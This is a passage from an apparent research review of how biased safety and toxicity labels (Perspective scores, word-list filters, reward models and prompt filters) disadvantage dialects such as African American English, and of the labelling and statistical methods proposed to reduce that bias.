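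The review's own trial benchmark, on teenagers' mental health, shows the same thing with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on assumptions about usage, and the researchers stress that it isn't a count of people actually harmed.

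A language model graded the replies in that trial. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 replies, and they differed mainly where the expert had read a meaning beyond the explicit wording. With so few replies, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The choice of grading method can matter even more. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of benchmarks, one of five grading methods marked more than twice as many of the same replies unsafe as any other did, so the five can't all be good measures of real harm.

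None of this shows that refusal rates or judges err more for some groups of people. Judges may well do so, given how the language models in Törnberg's experiment treated AAE, but those models labeled short messages rather than grading a chatbot's replies. The evidence so far supports calling these labels poor proxies but doesn't settle whether they are biased against anyone.

### The labels compared

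| Label | Target harm | Direction of error | Group-dependent? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User report | Abuse of a person or group | Mostly missed harm, with over-flagging of critics and of people whom organised campaigns target | Yes, it depends on who is reading | Good for bias between political sides in the US; only individual cases for organised reporting |
| Past removal | Abuse of a person or group | Mostly missed harm | Possibly, with misogyny among the least removed | Moderate for missed harm, from one platform up to 2020; weak for group differences |
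| Nudity or "racy" score | Unwanted exposure to sexual images | Over-flagging; missed harm varies by tool | Yes, against women in most tools tested | Good for direction, poor for size in commercial tools |
| "Shaheed" used of a listed person | Support for terrorist violence | Over-flagging | Yes, against speakers of Arabic and languages that borrowed the word | Good for direction, since Meta agrees; no error rate |
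| Toxicity score for text that names a group | Hostility toward the group | Over-flagging | Probably, against people who discuss that group | Weak, from isolated examples |
| Refusal of a harmful request | Injury that a model's reply causes or assists | Both | Not shown | Good that it is a poor proxy; little measurement of the harm itself |
| Judge model's verdict | Injury that a model's reply causes or assists | Unclear, varies by judge | Not shown for this task | Good that judges disagree; weak on which are right |

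## How does label bias pass into language models and filters?

A developer can use safety labels to filter a language model's training text, train classifiers that steer the model, reward good replies, screen users' prompts and grade the finished model. Biased labels can do damage at each stage. But a model may also handle a dialect badly because its training text contained little of it, even if every label were correct. Most studies compare how a system treats two dialects, which can reveal a gap but not which of these causes produced it.

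### One tool in many roles

Researchers and developers have used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool, at nearly all of these stages. It launched in 2017, was free, and gave any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for standalone tools like it has fallen.

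*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text. In the last three groups, which total 140 papers, the results or the data depended on Perspective being right.

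Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for annotators let them apply the label if either condition was met. A rude joke between friends who keep chatting isn't toxic under the public definition, but an annotator could label it toxic. This error could also affect some groups more than others if annotators hear one community's ordinary speech as rude.

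Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers that researchers could cite. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old data. One dataset was RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 text openings used to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM, a widely used benchmark.

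The two versions of Perspective scored the same texts differently, so they can't both be good measures of the same harm. The newer version may well be better if the old one over-flagged, but the rescoring can't show that because it compares Perspective only with itself.

### What filters removed from the training text

The crudest safety label is a word list. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers have used for training, dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version without this filter.

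| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| AAE | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to go. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be harmless. (So most of the pages they read were the kind of material the list was meant to catch.)

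A shortage of dialect data can't explain these removal rates, because a word list doesn't learn from data. Like the hospitals' cost label, the list accurately records something other than what it is meant to measure. Part of the gap could still reflect a real difference in content, if the AAE-aligned pages contained more sexual or abusive material than the white-aligned ones.

There is also some doubt about how many of the pages were in AAE. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with the 2016 model built from tweets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the same model had classified as AAE. The speakers found features of AAE in 45% of the pages that the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil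 Wayne.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE-aligned pages than white-aligned ones. Some of these filters detect toxicity, but others check whether a page is in English or resembles "high-quality" writing, so the 13 are not a count of filters with biased safety labels. A language detector, for example, can reject AAE simply because its developers trained it on too little AAE text.

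The sources of the text may matter more than the filters. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the pages in the 12 main collections that Deas and colleagues examined. In C4 the share was 0.07%, and it would have been 0.11% without the word list. The list made AAE scarcer, but there was already very little of it.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of filtering by training several models on versions of C4 from which they had removed pages with high Perspective scores. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text.

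The filtered models also became worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for AAE-aligned tweets than for white-aligned ones. It was also larger for text about actresses than about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. The models differed only in their training text, so the filtering caused the extra gap. It is harder to say how much of the gap came from Perspective's mistakes, because removing 78% of the pages could worsen predictions most for rare kinds of text even if Perspective had scored every page correctly. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would help separate the two effects.

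### Steering a model with labeled comments

A developer can steer a finished model away from toxic language instead of filtering the original training text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of doing this with GPT-2, an early language model. All four relied on a public set of comments with toxicity labels from Jigsaw. One method trained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic comments. The others used the labels to train a second model, which then guided GPT-2's choice of words or picked its least toxic reply.

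The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that come next. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Another method steered the model with adjustable strength. Before steering, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned versions with the same meaning. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

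Xu and colleagues blame the labeled comments, for two reasons. One is label bias, since annotators who don't know AAE may misjudge it as toxic. The other is that much real abuse targets minorities. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" therefore appear often in comments that annotators correctly labeled toxic, and a model can learn to avoid those words even from accurate labels. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it used only the existing labels. A third possible cause is that the labels came from online comments but the tests used tweets, and AAE tweets may resemble those comments less than white-aligned tweets do.

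### Reward models

After learning from web text, most chatbots are trained further on people's preferences. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any reply, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies with high scores. The annotators' choices are proxy labels for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

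In a common design, the difference between two replies' scores, r_A and r_B, gives the predicted chance that annotators prefer A:

chance that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose annotators choose a reply in standard English over an equally good one in AAE 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the standard English reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. During training, the chatbot then gets that extra reward whenever it uses standard English, so a mild preference among annotators consistently pushes it away from AAE.

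*Rejected Dialects* tests 17 reward models for this kind of bias. It takes 1,843 benchmark prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and translates all the text into AAE with rule-based software. A reward model is correct if it gives the better reply the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher in AAE.

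The paper also compares scores for the same text in the two varieties. On the machine-translated replies, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

The difference suggests that some of the apparent bias comes from the translation. When one part of the software was applied to social media posts, AAE speakers rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given lower scores because the writing was odd. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they are mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models are not built to score.

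All 17 models also scored standard English replies above AAE ones when the prompt was in AAE. This may not be a fault, because the paper cites a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less desirable than one that used standard English.

The datasets used to train reward models contain very little AAE, which *Rejected Dialects* suggests as a partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. The design does not show that annotators' prejudice caused the results.

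Newer evidence also points away from a uniform penalty. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, had ten reward models score the same correct answer to standard English and AAE versions of a problem. On average, the answer scored higher with the standard English version for algorithm problems and higher with the AAE version for logic and planning problems. All the differences were small. This is a different test because only the question changed dialect, but a general penalty for AAE should still have shown up.

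Some of the gap between AAE and standard English arises before models are trained on preference labels. Yang tested nine language models trained only on general text, and all nine predicted AAE worse than standard English with the same meaning. On average, they gave each token of AAE a probability about 43% lower. Filters on the training text may have contributed. This earlier gap makes it hard to identify the cause of bias in finished chatbots. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that all six models it tested assigned higher probabilities to standard English continuations, even after a passage in AAE. Biased rewards, scarce AAE in the training text, or both could explain that result.

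### Screening prompts

Companies that run image generators often check each prompt with a text filter before making the picture. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation tool. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

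| Variety | Harmless flagged, NSFW-T | Harmful flagged, NSFW-T | Harmful flagged, LatentGuard | Harmful flagged, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

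NSFW-T over-flagged Chicano English and AAE the most. Compared with standard English, it flagged about 17 percentage points more of the harmless prompts in AAE and 16 points more of the harmful ones, so it was stricter but about as good at telling them apart. In Chicano English, it flagged 28 points more of the harmless prompts but only 5 points more of the harmful ones, so it was worse at telling them apart. In Jamaican English, it flagged fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than in standard English.

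Kim and colleagues say that LatentGuard "over-flags" harmful prompts in AAE. But a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts, so the finding is better described as LatentGuard missing harmful prompts in standard English.

OpenAI's tool flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed more of the harmful ones in dialect. The differences are small compared with the 70% of harmful prompts it missed in standard English.

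To test whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard English prompts until a separate language model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. Typos matched to Chicano English changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by −0.1 points, compared with +28.2 for the dialect itself. Unfamiliarity explains more of the effect for OpenAI's tool. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the dialect itself.

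So NSFW-T reacted to something specific in the Chicano and AAE prompts, but that may not have been the dialect alone. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and GPT-5.4 sometimes added slang. In one prompt, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The researchers had another model translate the prompts back into standard English and found that the meaning had survived. That check could easily miss added slang, because translating back may remove it.

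The most useful evidence for separating the causes comes from a classifier that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard English prompts. Each dialect version in the test set kept the label of its original, so neither the training labels nor the test labels were biased against a dialect. The classifier's false positive rates on the dialects still differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points, though this varied a lot between training runs. The gap disappeared when the training data covered all the varieties equally. Too few dialect examples can therefore cause over-flagging without any label bias. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with NSFW-T, whose training labels may also have been biased.

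A safety-trained chatbot's refusals can also depend on particular words. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more requests when the user said he was Black, but refused almost none when the instructions were in AAE. The study used only one AAE instruction, so the result may not hold for the dialect in general.

### When the same tool filters and grades

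Welbl and colleagues filtered their training text with Perspective because it most closely matched their benchmark, which also used Perspective to grade the models. The benchmark grades therefore can't reveal the filter's mistakes.

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of harmless text in one dialect and 20% in another. If a model writes only harmless text, half in each dialect, the tool will flag 12.5% of its output. A second harmless model that uses only the first dialect will have 5% flagged, so the tool will rank it as safer. If the first model's developer uses the tool to filter its training text, the model will learn less of the second dialect and the tool will flag less of its output, even though that output was already harmless.

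Hartmann and colleagues describe such a loop in toxicity research. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods of steering language models. They then tested the results against Perspective, or against benchmarks it had labeled. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well on these tests. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative, so nobody knows how much the loop distorted published rankings.

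Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human judgment and found that, after strong measures against toxicity, raters considered most of the output scoring above 0.75 harmless. This is partly because when a model writes less toxic text, false alarms make up a larger share of the high scores that remain. But the false alarms also followed a pattern. For the model with the strictest filtering, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Trying to lower the scores further would mostly teach a model to avoid the word.

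Their evidence of a dialect bias in the grades is weaker. They had the same model continue each tweet 25 times. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of AAE-aligned tweets and 14% of white-aligned ones. Human raters saw no such gap, with average toxicity of 2% and 4%, but an average across continuations isn't comparable to the share of tweets with at least one toxic continuation. If every continuation within a group had the same chance of being toxic, Perspective's figures would correspond to rates of about 1.0% and 0.6% per continuation. The raters' averages had standard errors of 3 to 4 points, too large to detect a difference that small.

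Outsiders also can't tell why Perspective over-flags AAE. Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were or where all the text came from, so biased annotators, poor instructions and unrepresentative data are all possible causes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Researchers will be able to use the archive to reanalyse old results, but after the shutdown they won't be able to test Perspective on new pairs of matched texts, which would be the best way to measure how it responds to dialect.

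## Can better labelling remove the bias?

Better labelling can remove some of the bias if it addresses the cause. Developers who asked annotators about the wrong quantity need to change the question, and those whose annotators misread posts need better-informed annotators. The table shows what each remedy can fix.

| Remedy | Repairs a wrong choice of label? | Repairs faulty measurement? | Main cost |
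|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a quantity closer to the harm | Yes | No | New labels |
| Split one vague question into several | Partly | Yes, if annotators understood the question differently | More answers per post |
| Show the conversation and the speaker | No | Yes | Reading time, privacy |
| Recruit from affected groups | Only if the target is those groups' reaction | Yes, if recruits understand the posts better | Pay, and work for small communities |
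| Keep every answer and choose a panel later | Partly, because the developer can change whose judgement counts | Only if some annotators read the posts correctly | Personal data about annotators |
| Give a labelling model a written policy | Yes, if the policy describes the harm well | Only where unclear wording caused the errors | Writing and testing the policy |

### Asking a better question

The hospital researchers reduced bias by predicting illness as well as cost. A company that wants to find frightening posts could likewise label them for threats instead of swearing. The new label is still a proxy, since some threats frighten nobody, but it is closer to the harm. The company will usually have to relabel its existing data, because the old labels don't show which posts contain threats.

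Often the trouble is that one question combines several. Instead of asking whether a post is toxic, a developer can ask:

1. Whom does the post target, if anyone?
2. What does it do, such as threaten, insult, tease or quote somebody?
3. Would it be harmful if the author belonged to the group it mentions?
4. Would it be harmful if the author did not?

A fixed rule then turns the answers into a label. For "I saw his ass yesterday", an annotator who understands AAE will answer that the post targets nobody, so the rule can label it harmless even if the annotator dislikes swearing. An annotator who mistakes the post for an insult will still answer incorrectly.

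The last two questions matter most for slurs, because a single question would hide the large gap that Dorn and colleagues found between insiders' and outsiders' uses. Chatbot data have a similar problem. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both a user's request and the model's reply but only one safe-or-unsafe label, so annotators can easily judge the wrong part.

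Annotators can still disagree when asked a narrow question. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms whose organisers asked about reclamation separately from offensiveness, irony and stereotypes. Agreement on reclamation (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 in Italian but only 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English.

None of these studies compared split questions with a single question on the same posts and checked both against trusted labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Asking three annotators four questions about each of 10,000 posts requires 120,000 answers, compared with 30,000 for a single question. However, the developer can change the rule later without labelling everything again.

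### Showing annotators the context

Annotators can judge a post better if they see the messages around it, where it appeared and what the author has said about themselves. In the scam study, a detector caught far more scams when it followed the whole conversation, and an annotator who sees one message at a time lacks that context.

Telling labellers about the speaker can correct misreadings, but Garg and colleagues warn that it can also trigger prejudice. Showing them the surrounding messages is less risky because these may reveal a friendly exchange without drawing attention to anyone's race.

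The finished filter also needs the context, because better labels can't help it distinguish posts with identical text. Suppose 1,000 identical posts greet somebody with a slur, 700 from insiders and 300 from hostile outsiders, and annotators who see the context label them all correctly. A filter that reads only the text will learn that such a post has a 30% chance of being hateful. It must then either flag all 1,000, including the 700 harmless ones, or flag none and miss the 300 attacks.

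### Guessing who the author is

To test whether author information helps a filter, MultiPRIDE gave teams the authors' Twitter profiles in Italian and Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues expected an improvement, but scores were lower with profiles in more than half of the entries that teams ran both ways. The largest gain was about 0.03 in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed tweets. Two teams blamed uninformative profile text, such as "Music lover", for their lower scores.

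Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went further and inferred whether each tweet's author was LGBTQ+. They first used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to guess this from the tweet and the user's profile. The guess was yes for about 40% of the entries in both languages. They then trained a smaller model to predict these guesses and combined it with another model for detecting reclaimed language.

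| Macro F1 | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Development data: plain baseline | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Development data: with inferred identity | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Official test: organisers' baseline | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| Official test: better of two entries with inferred identity | 0.856 | 0.695 |

Neither difference on the development data was statistically significant. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the two systems statistically equivalent, but five training runs are too few to rule out a modest difference. In the official test, their system did worse than the organisers' baseline in Italian and about as well as it in Spanish. Both baselines also took the profiles as input, but neither inferred anyone's identity. The small classifier by Tekanlou and colleagues, which used no author information, scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.68 in Spanish.

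The system also made some alarming mistakes, such as classifying an Italian tweet as reclaimed even though the writer hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay people and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the signal about the author may have outweighed the hostile wording, but they could not establish the cause.

The guess about identity is itself a proxy label, and nobody checked it against how the users described themselves to researchers. DeepSeek was prompted to consider writing style, which encourages stereotyping. If a platform relied on such guesses, it could remove a gay man's joke because his writing didn't fit the model's stereotype of gay men. The platform would also hold a list of users' presumed sexual orientations, which could endanger them if the list leaked or a hostile government demanded it.

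Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and report only aggregate results. In the notes published with their code, they say that nobody should use the system to identify or expose LGBTQ+ users. But the method depends on guessing which users are LGBTQ+, and it did not improve accuracy. On this evidence, the intrusion on users' privacy isn't justified.

### Recruiting people who understand the posts

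Recruiters should start by identifying what annotators need to know to label the posts. For AAE, they should test whether recruits understand the dialect instead of inferring it from their race. Local knowledge can also matter. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

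MultiPRIDE gives an idea of the cost. It recruited 165 native speakers, tried to balance them by gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and paid them an average of about £9.60 an hour. Five people labelled each of 4,983 texts, giving 24,915 sets of answers. If each set took 30 seconds, the pay would come to about £2,000. Finding suitable people from a small community, or speakers of an uncommon language, could cost much more.

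The organisers then took a majority vote, which can still discard the judgement of the LGBTQ+ annotators. Recruiting annotators from minority groups therefore does little to include their views in the labels unless the developer also changes how it combines the answers.

A cheaper alternative is to ask a language model what a group would think. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. A model's single estimate of the percentage of women who would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

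This is possible because small panels are noisy. If half of all women would call a comment toxic, the average of five women's yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of 0.25/5, or 0.05. A model whose estimate is always off by 20 percentage points has a slightly lower squared error, 0.04. But with 50 women the panel's error falls to 0.005, while the model's stays at 0.04 however many times the developer queries it. The model can therefore be the better choice on a small budget and still have label bias.

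Models are also less reliable for the groups that developers find hardest to recruit. Amin and colleagues found that models made larger errors for narrowly defined groups and, in general, for less common ones. Most models were worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

### Keeping every annotator's answer

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's answers separately instead of predicting the majority vote. The predictions all use one shared language model, BERT, which learns from every post. Each annotator also has a small prediction layer, called a head, which learns only from the posts that person labeled. For a new post, the model predicts how every annotator would answer, and the developer can use the majority prediction or keep the differences between predictions.

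They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. The model's F1 score for predicting the majority label was 59.5, versus 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-vote model and 158 for training a separate model for every annotator.

The improvement came from fewer false alarms, but the model also missed more hate. The share of its flags that matched the majority label rose from 50% to 59%, while the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 69% to 60%. For example, it missed "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which all of the post's human annotators had called hateful. Because the test labels were majority votes, the result can't show whether the method corrects errors that most annotators share.

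The method also needs many labels from each annotator. On a dataset about emotions, where six of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 training examples, it beat the majority-vote model for only two of six emotions. It was more dependable at recognising contested posts. Disagreement between the heads tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a platform could use this disagreement to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

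### Letting a chosen panel decide

Predicting individual answers still leaves the developer to decide whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a comment. It then draws 100 random juries that fit the description, averages the ratings in each and takes the median of those averages. On the paper's 0-to-4 scale, an average of 1 or more means "toxic".

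Suppose the model predicts that AAE speakers would rate a friendly tweet in AAE 0.5 on average and other annotators would rate it 1.4. The verdict of a 12-person jury then depends on how many of its members speak AAE.

| AAE speakers | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.40 | Toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 1.18 | Toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 1.03 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 0.95 | Not toxic |
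| 12 | 0 | 0.50 | Not toxic |

The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict, which in this case is giving half the seats to AAE speakers. The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people. Its average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given people's demographic traits but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. For Black annotators, the full model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65.

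They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original dataset, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from using a different model rather than from the choice of jurors. The study had no independent measure of harm, so we can't tell how many of the changed verdicts were improvements.

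A jury can include only the kinds of people that the dataset identifies. This dataset recorded race, gender and politics but not dialect, so nobody could use it to form the AAE juries in the example. Some datasets record much more. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, lists an Indonesian dataset that includes annotators' disabilities, religion and presidential vote. Gordon and colleagues warn that such information could leak, and that a developer could deliberately choose racist jurors.

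### Newer models and the people they predict badly

A jury can represent dissenters only if the model predicts their answers well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed with others more often. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale, which is an increase of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

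This is partly to be expected, because these algorithms learn about one person from others, which pulls their predictions towards common opinions, and because careless annotators are hard for any model to predict. But it means that a developer can include a dissenter on the jury and still get a poor prediction of their vote.

Models did not predict annotators' labels significantly better when the annotators had labeled more examples. Asking dissenters for more labels may therefore not solve the problem, although the study didn't test this directly. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines could reduce careless errors, but they can also increase agreement by having everyone apply the same biased standard.

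*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. This was more accurate than both majority voting and individual models, and took less compute to train than a separate model for every annotator. Grouping people by how they label also avoids asking about their race or sexuality. But if someone's views fit none of the groups, they may again be averaged out.

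### Writing the definition into the prompt

When a language model does the labelling, the developer can put a written policy in its prompt. The policy might state that quoting a slur to condemn it is allowed, or that a threat counts as harmful even without swearing. The model labels each post according to the policy, and the developer can change the policy and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

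Oesterling and colleagues showed that changing the labelling instructions can change the labels even when the content is no more or less harmful. They told GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe in one set of labels and content about drugs as safe in another. Simple models trained on the first set relied on drug-related features, while those trained on the second relied on weapon-related features.

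A written policy makes the definition of a violation visible, but whoever writes the policy chooses that definition. If they count every slur as a violation, a model that follows the policy perfectly will over-flag reclaimed uses. People who think a label is wrong can point to the sentence responsible, which they can't do with thousands of unexplained votes, but they need access to the policy and some way to get it changed.

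When Amin and colleagues added a definition, a description of each level of toxicity and worked examples to the prompt, the estimates of women's opinions generally became more accurate. But the additions worked mainly by changing how strict the model was, and could turn underestimates into overestimates or the reverse. Asking models to reason before answering sometimes made the estimates worse, because the models started applying a rubric instead of predicting what people would think.

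A policy also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. An instruction to allow reclaimed slurs helps only if the model can recognise them. Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma such an instruction, and it mostly just made the model more lenient.

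## Can statistics or training methods correct the labels that exist?

Relabelling a dataset is expensive, so developers often try to correct the labels they already have. The simplest correction doesn't identify the wrong labels. It only estimates what share of a group's posts is harmful. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it rearranges the formula used earlier for groups A and B:

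true share harmful = (share labelled harmful − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In group B, annotators labelled 26% of posts harmful, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. The correction gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%, the true share of harmful posts. If the developer wrongly assumes that the FPR is 5%, as it is in group A, the estimate is 28%.

The labels would look the same in both cases, so every correction requires either outside evidence about the errors or an assumption about them.

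The correction also magnifies small mistakes in the error rates. In group B, each percentage point of error in the FPR moves the corrected share by about 1.5 points. A developer who measured the FPR on 100 harmless posts would get a rate above 26% about 6% of the time, which would make the corrected share negative.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. A second model judged each recommendation, and the researchers used human labels to measure and correct for the judge's errors. For the film catalogue MovieLens, they had only three human-labelled items that were missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.

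### Adding a trusted subset

Using language models as annotators has revived interest in this correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a trusted subset and derives the uncertainty of the corrected share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to divide the trusted labels between the two error rates that shortens the confidence interval. This division can matter a lot when harm is rare. In group B, a small error in the FPR shifts the result nine times as much as an equal error in the TPR, so most of the checking should be of harmless posts.

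Prediction-powered inference uses a trusted subset differently. It starts with the share of harmful posts in the subset, then adjusts for how typical the subset is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a refined version of this method, called PPI++:

true share harmful = trusted share in subset + λ × (labelled share in all posts − labelled share in subset)

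Suppose careful readers find that 11% of a random subset of group B's posts are harmful, while the ordinary annotators labelled 27% of that subset and 26% of all the group's posts harmful. If λ is 1, the estimate for the whole group is 11 + (26 − 27), or 10%. If λ is 0, the method ignores the ordinary labels and the estimate stays at 11%. In PPI++, λ is set to the value that makes the estimate least noisy.

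The table shows each method's standard error, in percentage points, for the invented groups. It assumes 400 trusted labels per group on randomly chosen posts and a very large number of ordinary labels.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.1 | 1.4 |

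In group B, the Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the ordinary labels and reporting the trusted share. Even with the best λ, the ordinary labels barely help. They are more useful in group A, where they have fewer errors and correction is less needed.

Unlike PPI++, which needs trusted labels for each model's own replies, the Rogan–Gladen correction lets a developer reuse the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that one set of rates can be used to grade several language models if the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. But reuse is risky when error rates differ between groups, as with the developer who got 28% for group B after reusing group A's false positive rate.

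The labelling form can also bias a trusted subset. In the study of recommendations, the form showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this may have made them more likely to agree with it. The careful readers who label a trusted subset should therefore do so without seeing the original labels.

An auditor can use these methods to find out how much harm a group's posts contain, but the methods don't identify which posts a filter should leave up. Getting the filter to make that distinction requires changing how it is trained.

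### Correcting the loss

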